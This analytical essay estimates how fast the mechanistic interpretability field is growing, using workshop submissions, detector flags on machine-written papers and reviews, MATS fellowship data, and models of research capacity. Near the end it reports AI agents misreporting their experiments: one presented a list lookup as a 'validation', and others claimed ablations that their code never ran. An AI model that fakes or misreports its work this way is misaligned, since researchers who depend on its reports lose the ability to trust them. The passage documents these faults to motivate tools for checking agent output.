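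False alarms seem to be rare. NeurIPS cites internal and external audits that found a rate below 0.1%. It also ran its own check on 159 papers that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. All scored below 50%. But zero false alarms in 159 papers only rules out a rate above about 2%, so the check is consistent with the audits' figure and too small to confirm it.

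The NeurIPS chairs also tested which kinds of language-model help Pangram flags, using ten passages from the same conference. Pangram didn't flag passages that a model had only proofread or lightly edited, or those in which the model had written the last 20% or less. It did flag passages that the model had written from a one-sentence plan. Ten passages is a very small sample. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged a quarter of all proofread texts, there would be about a 6% chance that it flagged none in ten.

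Subtracting the heavily flagged papers would therefore not give the true number of researchers. The detector's results are better evidence about trends. The same program, with the same thresholds, gave much higher scores in 2026 than in 2024, and false alarms could explain that only if people had started to write more like chatbots. NeurIPS found a similar rise over one year in its evaluations and datasets track, where the share of papers scoring at least 90% went from 0.8% to 9.3%.

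### Using acceptance as a test of quality

Another way to exclude people who did little real research is to count only the papers the workshop accepted. In 2024 it accepted 93 of 143 submissions, or 65%.

The acceptance rate for 2026 can be calculated with or without virtual posters. The workshop received 801 submissions but had room for only about 200 posters at the venue, so the chairs accepted the other papers that met their standard as virtual posters. Counting only the posters at the venue gives a rate of 25%. That mostly reflects the size of the room, so it doesn't show that the workshop became far harder to get into than in 2024, when the rate was 65%. The full rate, which includes virtual posters, is higher than 25%. If it had been 65% again, the workshop would have accepted about 520 papers, some 320 of them as virtual posters.

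The in-person posters still give a useful lower bound. More than 200 papers met the standard in 2026, compared with 93 two years earlier, so the number of accepted papers grew by at least 48% a year. The bound is probably much too low because it leaves out all the virtual posters.

This assumes that the standard itself stayed the same, and the reviews give some reason for doubt. People wrote nearly all the reviews in 2024. In 2026, Pangram flagged at least one chunk in half of them and every chunk in 17%. This isn't unusual. Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* reports that Pangram's makers found 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 to be fully machine-written. (The company sells the detector, and it gave the workshop's chairs free use of it.)

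Machine-written reviews also gave heavily machine-written papers higher scores than human-written reviews did, an average recommendation of 3.82 versus 3.08. The chairs compared only papers and reviews that Pangram had classified with confidence.

The two kinds of review may have covered different papers, which could explain the difference, so the chairs also looked at 24 heavily machine-written papers that had received at least one of each. The machine-written reviews gave these papers scores 1.38 points higher on average, and higher marks on all four of the more specific ratings. That is a large gap, though from a small sample. Chatbots may write generous reviews of any paper, good or bad, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that language models prefer their own style.

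The workshop may therefore have accepted some weak papers that a human reviewer would have rejected. The effect can't have been overwhelming, since heavily flagged papers were still accepted much less often than others. But growth in accepted papers is a slightly less reliable measure of growth in good research than it seems.

### Newcomers, coauthors and changes in the rules

A first author at a workshop may never write another interpretability paper. Under the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's open rules, a student could submit a term project with little extra effort. The bound of 675 to 725 covers everyone who led a submission for one deadline, including any who lost interest before the workshop two months later. Authors who returned from one edition to the next would be better evidence of a lasting field, but the chairs' figures cover repeat authors only within a single edition.

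These counts also leave out coauthors. If joint papers had the same average number of authors in both years, total authorships rose about fivefold, roughly as much as first authors did. But the number of different people could have grown more slowly, because a research group whose members each lead a paper may list the same colleagues on all of them. This is quite plausible when AI tools make it easier for each member to run a separate project.

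Outsiders can't check this because workshops usually publish only the papers they accept. The chairs have suggested releasing author names for every submission after review, as ICLR already does, so that people take more care over what they submit. That would also let anyone count the different authors, including those whose papers were rejected.

Rule changes could have increased submissions even if the number of researchers stayed the same. The workshop allowed papers under review elsewhere from the start, but in 2024 it refused any that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In 2026 it took papers already accepted for ICML's main conference. The 2024 rule would have excluded one such paper, on a fast interpretability method for language models and similar networks, which Heidelberg University announced eight days before the workshop's deadline.

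This probably explains only a small part of the rise. Rigg's search found a little over 100 interpretability papers among the submissions to ICLR 2025. Suppose ICML 2026 received three times as many and accepted 27.5% of them, its overall acceptance rate in 2024. About 90 papers would then have become eligible. Even if all of them had been submitted to the workshop, they would make up only 14% of the extra submissions.

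The looser definition of interpretability since 2025 may have added more papers. Nobody has published a breakdown by subject, so it's hard to say how many of the 801 papers would have seemed out of place in 2024. But the first call for papers was already broad, so the change in wording seems unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in first authors.

The workshop has also become better known, and some people may have sent it papers they would once have sent elsewhere. If it had grown mainly this way, similar events should have shrunk. BlackboxNLP didn't shrink, though it might have grown faster without a competitor. NeurIPS and ICML also host many other workshops that could have lost papers to this one.

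For these reasons, 143% a year is too high an estimate of the growth in people doing serious work in mechanistic interpretability. A rate between 50% and 125% seems more likely. The low end is close to the growth in accepted papers, and the high end is close to the growth in the number of different first authors.

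## How many people the training programmes add

The number of people doing serious work in mechanistic interpretability may be growing by 50% to 125% a year. Many newcomers learn the work at university, but some come through research fellowships, which train people for careers in AI safety. Fellowships often publish how many people they take, so an outsider can check how much of this growth they could account for.

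### How a research fellowship works

The main example is MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program and covers AI safety as a whole. Applicants first choose broad research areas, then apply to individual streams, each led by one or more mentors with their own agenda. They may also have to do interviews, coding assessments or work tests, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a full-time research project, mostly in Berkeley or London, and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget.

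Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants. Co-executive director Ryan Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from about January 2026, that about 75% of all fellows go on to the extension. The two figures are consistent if about 94% of fellows apply. The cohort figures already include people on extensions, so adding extension places to new places would count them twice.

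Nanda's stream has an extra stage that could cause a similar mistake. For summer 2026, MATS (2025) advertised a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, followed by a 12-week research phase for about eight of them. Counting everyone in the exploration phase would make the stream look about four times as large as its research phase.

The figures below cover only MATS, so they give a minimum for fellowships as a whole. Kidd also recommended ARENA, SPAR, LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA and Astra, and Anthropic runs its own fellowship.

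### Cohort sizes and the share in interpretability

MATS's first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to its *Summer 2022*. The programme grew to 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, and to about 90 fellows and 40 mentors the following summer. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and the plan for summer 2026 was 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

| Cohort | Fellows | Share in interpretability | Interpretability fellows |
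|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 (pilot) | about 5 | – | – |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | – | – |
| Winter 2022–23 and summer 2023 together | about 115–120 (estimate) | – | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 44% | 28 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 35% (planned) | 32 |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 40 (estimate) | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | – | – |
| Winter 2026 | about 80 (estimate) | 26% | 21 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | – | 31, if the share was still 26% |

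The estimates come from running totals. In a 2024 MATS survey, 72 people responded, or 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes, which implies about 157 alumni. Subtracting the pilot and summer 2022 cohorts leaves about 120 for the next two. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, gives 213 fellows for the first five programmes, which would leave 114 for the same two cohorts after subtracting the other three.

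The host of the podcast put the total number of MATS alumni at 446, and by May 2026 MATS reported 527. The difference of 81 is roughly the size of the winter 2026 cohort. The figure for winter 2024–25 is 446 minus the other cohorts. It may be too low, because some people attend MATS twice and the total may count them only once.

MATS's summer cohorts grew by 40% a year between 2022 and 2026, but by only about 15% a year after 2024. MATS is also running more cohorts. Kidd said it would start three programmes in 2026, and the first autumn cohort began on 28 September.

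The share of MATS fellows in interpretability fell from 44% in winter 2023–24 to about 26% two years later. The fall seems at least partly deliberate. When MATS planned to cut the share to 35%, interpretability was still the most popular subject among applicants and prospective mentors, but MATS wanted to put more fellows into oversight and control. It has since added other subjects, with new tracks for biosecurity and for founding organisations in *Autumn 2026*.

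The 26% may describe mentors instead of fellows, because the host had asked Kidd how many mentors worked in each area. If so, the share of fellows could be higher, since some interpretability mentors take many fellows. Nanda had ten in one winter cohort, while the summer 2026 programme planned barely more than one fellow per mentor.

The categories are also loose. Nanda's stream now includes work done without examining the inside of a model, and the stream run by Anthropic's researchers covers "model internals" along with several other subjects. None of the current tracks is called interpretability, so interpretability's share will be harder to follow.

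If the percentages are about right, the summer cohort had about 30 interpretability fellows in 2024 and probably about 30 in 2026, although the whole cohort grew by a third. Most of the growth in interpretability places would therefore have to come from the extra autumn cohort.

### Applicants

Applications have grown faster than places. The counts below come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned analysis. Its text contradicts its table on applicants' education, but the counts look plausible.

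| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 7.6 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 6.7 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | about 6 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 5.4 |

Winter cohorts attract fewer applicants, so it's best to compare only summers. Summer applications grew 37% a year from 2024 to 2026, slightly below the 40% to 70% that Kidd gave. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the last stage, and 120 received offers (MATS, 2026).

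These numbers measure interest in AI safety careers, not growth in the field. Someone who applies three times, whether to one programme or several, is counted three times. MATS had also only recently started to advertise, so some of the increase may reflect better publicity. Kidd reported that applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, were growing even faster, by about 370% a year. He contrasted these rates with growth of about 25% a year in the field itself, but he took that figure from McAleese's work, so it also leaves out hiring at existing organisations.

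### What former fellows do

In the 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment research, 49% in a job or internship and 29% independently. Only 1.4% were working on AI capabilities.

But most alumni didn't answer, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to. The 78% corresponds to 56 people. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 or so who didn't reply were still doing alignment research, to 90%, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range much. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each former fellow worked, which should give a better estimate.

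Later figures are similar. Kidd said 80% of the 446 alumni had permanent jobs in AI safety, although he included independent researchers who live on grants. In May 2026, MATS reported 80% for alumni who graduated before 2025. It has since changed the figure on its website to 75%, but it now includes everyone who graduated before 2026.

If the rate for older alumni is still 80%, a combined rate of 75% implies about 65% for those who graduated in 2025. The lower rate needn't mean that recent fellows are less successful, since some will have gone back to finish a degree or spent much of the following year on an extension.

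A survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025 adds little. Its 123 respondents were about 28% of the alumni at the time, and MATS warns that they were self-selected and that the results lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

All of these figures are for AI safety as a whole. The 2024 survey found that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who planned to continue with research, but it didn't report how many worked on it. A fellow who trains in interpretability and then takes a job testing models for dangerous abilities counts as a success in all of these figures, but doesn't increase the number of interpretability researchers.

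Another problem is that some people attend more than one programme, so adding up the programmes' totals counts them more than once. Among 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and related subjects, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of the 218 from MATS, 45 had done another, most of them before MATS. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

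If 21.5% of people attend exactly two programmes and the rest attend one, 1,000 people fill 1,215 places. Adding up the cohorts of every programme would then overstate the number of people by 21.5%. Two programmes can also count the same person as an alumnus who found a job in the field.

### A stock-and-flow calculation

To see what growth the fellowships can support, suppose the field starts the year with S people. During the year, F people complete an interpretability fellowship and a share c of them take a job in the field. Another H people enter by other routes, and a share x of the original stock leaves. The growth rate is

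g = (cF + H) / S − x.

S is 122, the number of staff in McAleese's interpretability category. F is about 52 if 26% of the fellows in the winter and summer cohorts of 2026 work on interpretability. An autumn cohort of 100 would raise F to 78 a year, but that cohort size is only a guess.

The conversion rate c has to be lower than the 75% to 80% who stay in AI safety, because some fellows change subject, start a doctorate or join a team that isn't among the 122, such as Google DeepMind's. The calculation uses 50% for c and assumes that 10% of the existing staff leave each year. Both figures are guesses.

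If 26 of the 52 fellows join and about 12 researchers leave, the number of researchers grows from 122 to 136, an increase of 11%. The table shows the growth at other conversion rates, still assuming that 10% of researchers leave and nobody enters by other routes.

| Share of fellows who join | Growth with 52 fellows a year | Growth with 78 fellows a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 6% |
| 50% | 11% | 22% |
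| 75% | 22% | 38% |

Each additional percentage point in the exit rate lowers the growth rate by one percentage point. If a fifth of the staff left each year, the first row would show a decline.

MATS alone could therefore support growth of about 21% a year, the rate McAleese found for technical safety as a whole, but only if it ran three cohorts a year or a high share of its fellows joined the field. It couldn't double the number of interpretability researchers in a year, because even if all 78 fellows joined and nobody left, the number would grow by 64%. If 10% of researchers left each year, doubling the number would take 134 new people, and matching the 143% growth in workshop submissions would take 187.

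Suppose that other fellowships together train another 52 interpretability researchers a year, and that a fifth of them also attend MATS. That adds about 42 people not already counted through MATS. If half of those 42 join the field, growth rises from 11% to about 29%.

The same intake had a much larger effect when the field was smaller. The interpretability organisations grew from between 15 and 32 staff in 2022 to 122 in 2025, a net increase of 30 to 36 a year. MATS trained about 60 interpretability fellows across its winter 2023–24 and summer 2024 cohorts. If half of the fellows joined these organisations each year, they could account for most or all of that increase, before allowing for people who left. Some fellows also started organisations. One from summer 2024 co-founded Decode Research, which is on McAleese's list.

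Adding 30 people nearly doubles a field of 32 but expands a field of 122 by only 25%, so growth slows if the intake stays constant. If 26 people join and 10% of the field leaves each year, growth falls from 11% in the first year to about 5% in the fifth. The field never exceeds 260 people, because at that size as many leave as join. To keep growing at 21% a year, the field's intake must also grow by 21% a year. The number of interpretability fellows in each MATS cohort has been roughly flat, and a shortage of mentors may make it hard to increase.

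Fellows also do research during the fellowship, which a staff list leaves out. Fifty-two people working for 12 weeks each provide 12 FTE over a year. If 75% of them stay for six more months, they add about 20 more. The total of about 32 FTE is a quarter of the 122 staff, even if no fellow ever takes a job in the field.

### Doctoral students and direct hires

Organisations also hire people who never did a fellowship. If 20 people a year joined straight from interpretability doctorates and another 20 from other jobs, such as software engineering, they and 26 former fellows would add 66 people a year, and the number of researchers would grow by 44% a year. With 78 fellows a year instead of 52, it would grow by 55%, which is at the low end of the range for 2022 to 2025.

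So staff numbers can grow fast, but that depends on these other routes at least as much as on MATS. Twenty direct hires a year seems modest when Anthropic's interpretability team advertised at least seven posts in June 2024 alone. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team, which is separate from its interpretability team, was tripling every year.

Hiring doesn't always add to the field, though. If Goodfire recruits someone from Anthropic, both companies' figures change but the field stays the same size. The three routes also overlap. One respondent to the 2024 survey had done MATS and was about to pause a doctorate to join Anthropic, and could easily be counted three times. The calculation requires 66 different new people.

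MATS has also opened a residency with up to 30 places a year. If about a quarter of the residents work on interpretability, that is up to seven or eight people a year, some of whom may already be in the field.

Doctoral students affect counts of authors even more. They can submit a workshop paper in their first year, so a surge in new students could raise the number of authors several years before it raises the number of staff. This may be one reason the workshop has grown so much faster than the organisations.

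MATS can account for only a small part of the workshop's growth. Between the May 2024 and May 2026 deadlines, the number of different first authors rose by at least 537. MATS trained roughly 100 people in interpretability over the same period, assuming the share of its fellows in the field fell steadily from 35% to 26%. Even if all of them were new first authors in 2026, they would make up less than a fifth of the increase. The rest must have come from universities, companies, other programmes and people working on their own.

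## What growth in numbers means for research capacity

Research capacity, the amount of useful research a field can produce in a given period, probably grows more slowly than the number of researchers, though it's hard to say how much more slowly. It also depends on supervision, computing power and reviewing. If the number of interpretability researchers doubled, some newcomers would need supervision that nobody had time to give, and others would repeat work already under way.

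### A simple production function

Economists describe research with production functions, which are formulas that relate inputs to output. The simplest one that allows for crowding is

Y = k × N^λ,

where Y is the field's output in a year, N is the number of researchers, and k is what one researcher would produce alone. The exponent λ sets the returns to extra people. If λ is 1, twice as many people do twice as much. If it is below 1, each newcomer adds less than the one before.

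The table applies three values of λ to a doubling, a fivefold rise, and three annual growth rates. The fivefold rise is roughly how much the number of first authors at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grew in two years. The annual rates are McAleese's 21% for technical safety staff, and 50% and 125%, the two ends of the likely range for mechanistic interpretability.

| λ | Headcount doubles | Headcount rises fivefold | 21% a year | 50% a year | 125% a year |
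|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times the output | 5.00 times | 21% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 3.34 times | 15% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2.24 times | 10% | 22% | 50% |

Output takes 1/λ times as long to double as headcount does. If headcount grows by 50% a year, it doubles in 1.7 years, and with a λ of 0.5, output doubles in 3.4 years.

The exponent also determines how much neglectedness matters. Suppose one field has 100 researchers, another has 10,000, and k is the same in both. An extra person then adds 100^(1−λ) times as much to the smaller field as to the larger one. That is 10 times as much if λ is 0.5, about 3 times as much if λ is 0.75, and the same amount if λ is 1. Anyone who joins interpretability because few people work on it is therefore assuming that λ is below 1, which implies that the field's capacity will grow more slowly than its numbers.

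### Evidence about the exponent

Nobody seems to have estimated λ for interpretability. Studies of other fields support the equation's general form more strongly than any particular exponent. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared the number of authors in a field with its publications and citations, and found scaling laws of this kind in every field examined, including physics, mathematics and economics.

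The closest evidence for young fields comes from Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), who compared the number of new papers with the number of new authors in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*. They found that the exponents relating the two could reflect either increasing or decreasing returns, so λ may be above 1 in a new field. That could happen in interpretability if one person writes a software library that saves everyone else time. But papers are easier to produce than understanding, so the exponent for papers may be higher than the exponent for useful research.

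Economists tend to find lower returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, cites a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research inputs. Economists call this "stepping on toes", because people who work on the same subject at the same time get in each other's way. Some of this has already happened in interpretability, for example when Olah's team and academics studied much the same problem under different names. But the economic studies usually measure output by patents or productivity, and neither would be a sensible measure of progress in interpretability.

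The workshop provides a rough check on λ. Its submissions and first authors both rose about fivefold between 2024 and 2026, which would put λ at about 1, but the two counts almost have to rise together because every paper has one first author. Accepted papers are a better measure of output. They rose from 93 to more than 200, and at exactly 200, λ would be ln(200/93) / ln 5, or just under 0.5. That is a lower limit, because the chairs also accepted virtual posters. If the acceptance rate stayed at 65%, λ would again be about 1. Even that estimate may be too high, since AI tools probably raised each person's output over the same period.

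### Whether research gets harder over time

Returns can also fall because researchers make the easy discoveries first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of some useful quantity by the number of researchers trying to improve it. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Chip makers kept up this pace for decades, but they came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

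In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues calculated that research productivity fell by an average of 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for crop yields. They also found that, across the whole American economy since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. They estimated effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, so the 23-fold rise is not based on a headcount of researchers.

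Bloom and colleagues describe a change over decades, which would appear in the formula above as a fall in k. Their results don't give a value for λ, which describes what happens when more people work at the same time. Suppose k falls by 6.8% a year in interpretability as well. If staff numbers grow by 21% a year and λ is 0.5, output grows by only about 2.5% a year. If staff numbers grow by 50% a year and λ is 0.75, output grows by 26%. Fast staff growth can therefore outweigh a fair amount of added difficulty, at least until that growth slows.

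Estimates of research productivity also depend heavily on how one measures output. Bloom and colleagues treat every doubling of chip density as the same amount of progress. Over 43 years, a doubling every two years multiplies density by about three million. If every extra transistor counted equally instead, each researcher would have become more than 100,000 times as productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

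Interpretability has the same ambiguity. If the aim is to explain a fixed share of what happens inside the newest models, researchers have to explain more every year as long as those models keep growing. By that measure, much work remains. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, and thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. But if a single well-tested method for catching deceptive models would be enough, the number of unexplained features matters much less.

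*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in Asterisk magazine, gives a different explanation for the slowdown. It reports that Teresa Fort and colleagues counted patents instead of inferring the number of new ideas from growth. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen 50% since 1977, although the data vary too much to be sure that it rose at all. Breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, have tripled per dollar of research spending. According to this account, researchers are as inventive as before, but markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. Interpretability could have a similar problem if researchers develop good tests that no company uses. Hiring more researchers would then do little for safety, however high λ was.

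For now, a falling k is probably a smaller problem for interpretability than a low λ. The industries that Bloom and colleagues studied had decades to use up their easy discoveries. Bloom and colleagues also cite evidence that inventors file their first patents later in life than they used to, apparently because they have more to learn before they can contribute. Interpretability doesn't require that much preparation yet, and Nanda advises beginners to spend at most a month on the basics before starting small research projects.

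### Whether large fields slow down

Chu and Evans (2021) studied crowding more directly in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. They used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see what changes when a field publishes more papers each year.

As a field grows, the ranking of its most-cited papers changes less from year to year. When a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of its 50 most-cited papers has a predicted correlation of 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year, the predicted correlation is 0.74. New papers also become less disruptive, meaning that later authors are less likely to cite them in place of the work they built on. The table gives the predicted shares and the number of papers each implies.

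| Papers a year | Disruptive papers | Papers in the top 5% for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

Disruptive papers make up a smaller share of all papers as the total grows, but their number still rises. When the total grows 100-fold, the number of disruptive papers grows about 27-fold (λ = 0.71), and the number of the most disruptive papers grows about 7-fold (λ = 0.42). These exponents relate numbers of disruptive papers to the total number of papers, so they would apply to researchers only if the number of papers per person stayed constant.

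Chu and Evans suggest two reasons for the pattern. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. When many new ideas appear at once, each gets too little attention to spread through the whole field.

The data can't rule out causes other than size. Large fields also tend to be old. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether small, new fields explore many directions until they settle on a fruitful one, which then helps them grow. In that case, a stable list of leading papers would be a sign of success. They found that size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but they didn't fully exclude this explanation.

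Interpretability is at the small end of the table. The workshop received 801 submissions in 2026. A field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and grows by 50% to 125% annually would reach 10,000 a year in about three to six years. Crowding could begin sooner because the subjects in the study are broad. Artificial intelligence as a whole is one of the ten largest subjects, and interpretability papers already compete with other AI papers for readers. Specialists may be less affected, since a few hundred people can still follow each other's work.

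Based on this, a λ between 0.5 and 0.75 seems a reasonable guess. At those values, a fivefold increase in researchers would produce 2.2 to 3.3 times as much useful research.

### Supervision, computing power and reviewing

Output can also lag behind headcount because other things researchers need don't grow as fast. The most important is probably supervision. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people in AI safety, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the kinds of researcher they lacked. MATS sorted researchers into Connectors, who develop new research directions, Iterators, who are good at running experiments and learning from them quickly, and Amplifiers, who can do research but are most valuable as managers and communicators.

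Safety teams at the large AI companies wanted experienced Iterators most, because they had a backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators, while those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most. Few wanted another Connector unless the person had a strong record. Many interviewees said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors."

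The interviews covered technical safety as a whole, and MATS warned that people disagreed about future needs. The interviews also reflect what existing organisations want. One reader compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it needs, since a Connector may be more useful as the founder of a new organisation.

The shortage of managers seems to extend to interpretability. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described managers as its most important hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth. A member of the MATS team estimated that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators.

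A hypothetical example shows how this could lower λ. A field has 100 junior researchers and 15 managers, who can each supervise eight people, or 120 in total. The number of juniors then doubles to 200, but the number of managers rises only to 18, who can supervise 144. If only supervised juniors produce anything useful, output rises by 44% instead of 100%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.53. That assumption is too strict for interpretability, which Nanda considers unusually easy to learn alone. The shortage should also ease as some juniors become managers, so λ is probably lower over one year than over five.

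A lack of computing power holds back fewer people than one might expect. Amodei wrote that researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. Nanda advises beginners to start with a free online service and rent a processor later. A software library he recommends gives outsiders remote access to some large models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

That doesn't help with the most capable commercial models, whose weights are not public. Large projects also need specialised engineers. A member of Anthropic's team said its big 2024 study of features would have been completely impossible without them. If output (Y) depends equally on the number of researchers (N) and on access to models and computing power (C), so that Y = k × N^0.5 × C^0.5, doubling both inputs doubles output, but doubling only the number of researchers raises it by about 41%. A surge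 of new academics could therefore teach us a great deal about small open models and much less about the systems that companies are about to release.

Reviewing takes a modest amount of time in total, but relatively few people can do it well. If each of the 801 workshop submissions needed three reviews of four hours, the total would be about 9,600 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work. Split among 700 first authors, that is less than two working days each. If only 120 experienced researchers could judge the papers properly, each would spend two full working weeks on this workshop alone. That workload may help explain why some reviewers let language models write their reviews.

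### Too few people or too many

Amodei thinks the field is far too small. He asked for many more academic and independent researchers, and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He also thought it was an ideal time to join, because recent work on circuits had opened up many directions that could be pursued in parallel. If he is right, newcomers can work on different problems without duplicating each other's work, and λ is close to 1. Amodei has an interest in a larger field, because Anthropic recruits interpretability researchers and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from their work, but he was also encouraging his competitors to invest.

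Nanda has written that 99% of machine-learning researchers neglect interpretability, in a passage he called "incredibly biased". The number looks more like a figure of speech than a measurement, but it may not be far off. In 2026 the workshop received about 3% as many submissions as ICML's main conference, although many people submit to only one of the two. But the 99% figure is a weak argument for expansion, because in a discipline with a hundred topics of equal size, 99% of researchers would neglect each one.

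The case for fewer people is that each additional experimenter may add less. A reader of the MATS interviews suggested that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably made most of the easy discoveries. The member of the MATS team replied that the threshold was more likely a few orders of magnitude higher, because teams had so many experiments waiting. By that estimate, the field could employ tens of thousands of people before the easy problems ran out. Neither had data on how many easy problems remain, but the backlog is some evidence that a field of a few hundred hasn't run out.

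A backlog would also arise if supervisors thought of experiments faster than their teams could run them, and it doesn't show that all the experiments are worth running. When MATS decided to cut interpretability's share of its places, it evidently thought some people would contribute more in other areas of safety.

In an online discussion of why companies fund interpretability, one commenter argued that the field has no shortage of junior applicants because the work teaches skills they can take to very well-paid machine-learning jobs. He added that companies like to sponsor training in it because some trainees may later help build more capable models. Another commenter doubted that companies hire with this in mind, but agreed that many people probably enter the field partly for the skills. A third wondered whether people with engineering experience simply choose the part of safety research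 that suits them.

Juniors don't seem to be scarce. MATS can take only a small share of its applicants, though they apply for all areas of safety. A funder who pays to train one more beginner may mostly change which beginner gets the place. Experienced researchers who can supervise others are much harder to find, and Amodei's case for more people is strongest for them. The member of the MATS team claimed that five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in mechanistic interpretability than 30 Iterators. He offered no evidence for those numbers, but if they are even roughly right, the mix of people matters more than the total.

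### AI agents as research labour

AI systems already do some of the field's work. Anthropic found 30 million features and used an AI system to label them. A person who spent one minute on each feature would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

Agents can go further and carry out whole experiments. In a November talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called the subject "a dream problem" for them. The experiments run entirely on computers, and researchers can test many of the claims by altering the model to see what changes. Tan said that ordinary coding agents could already search for a circuit in a model when asked. He thought the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the results.

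His team is building an agent called MechEvalAgent to check the work of other agents. It examines whether the code carried out the original plan, whether another agent can reproduce the findings, and whether the findings help predict what happens in new situations. The team's tests found some serious faults. One agent's "validation" ran no experiment and only looked up whether a component was on a list. Others claimed to have removed parts of a model to test their effect, but their code didn't remove them.

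Tan gave examples without saying how often such faults occur, and models have improved a lot since. It will also be hard to show that the checking agent is reliable. Even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise, and Tan admitted that his team doesn't yet know how to evaluate the agent.

The time needed to check results limits how much agents can increase a researcher's output. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of a researcher's time, 70 on experiments and 30 on checking. If agents reduce the 70 hours to 7, the project takes 37 hours, and the researcher can complete 2.7 times as many. But if machine-made results take twice as long to check, the project takes 67 hours and the gain falls to 1.5 times. With that much checking, the researcher could complete only 1.7 times as many projects even if the experiments took no human time.

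AI agents also change which people the field needs. In September 2025, Nanda told beginners that language models struggled to beat experts but often beat novices. If that is still true, agents mainly add labour that is already plentiful and make experienced supervisors more valuable. A laboratory with three experienced researchers and forty agents might then produce more than one with the same three researchers and ten students, despite having less than a quarter as many people.
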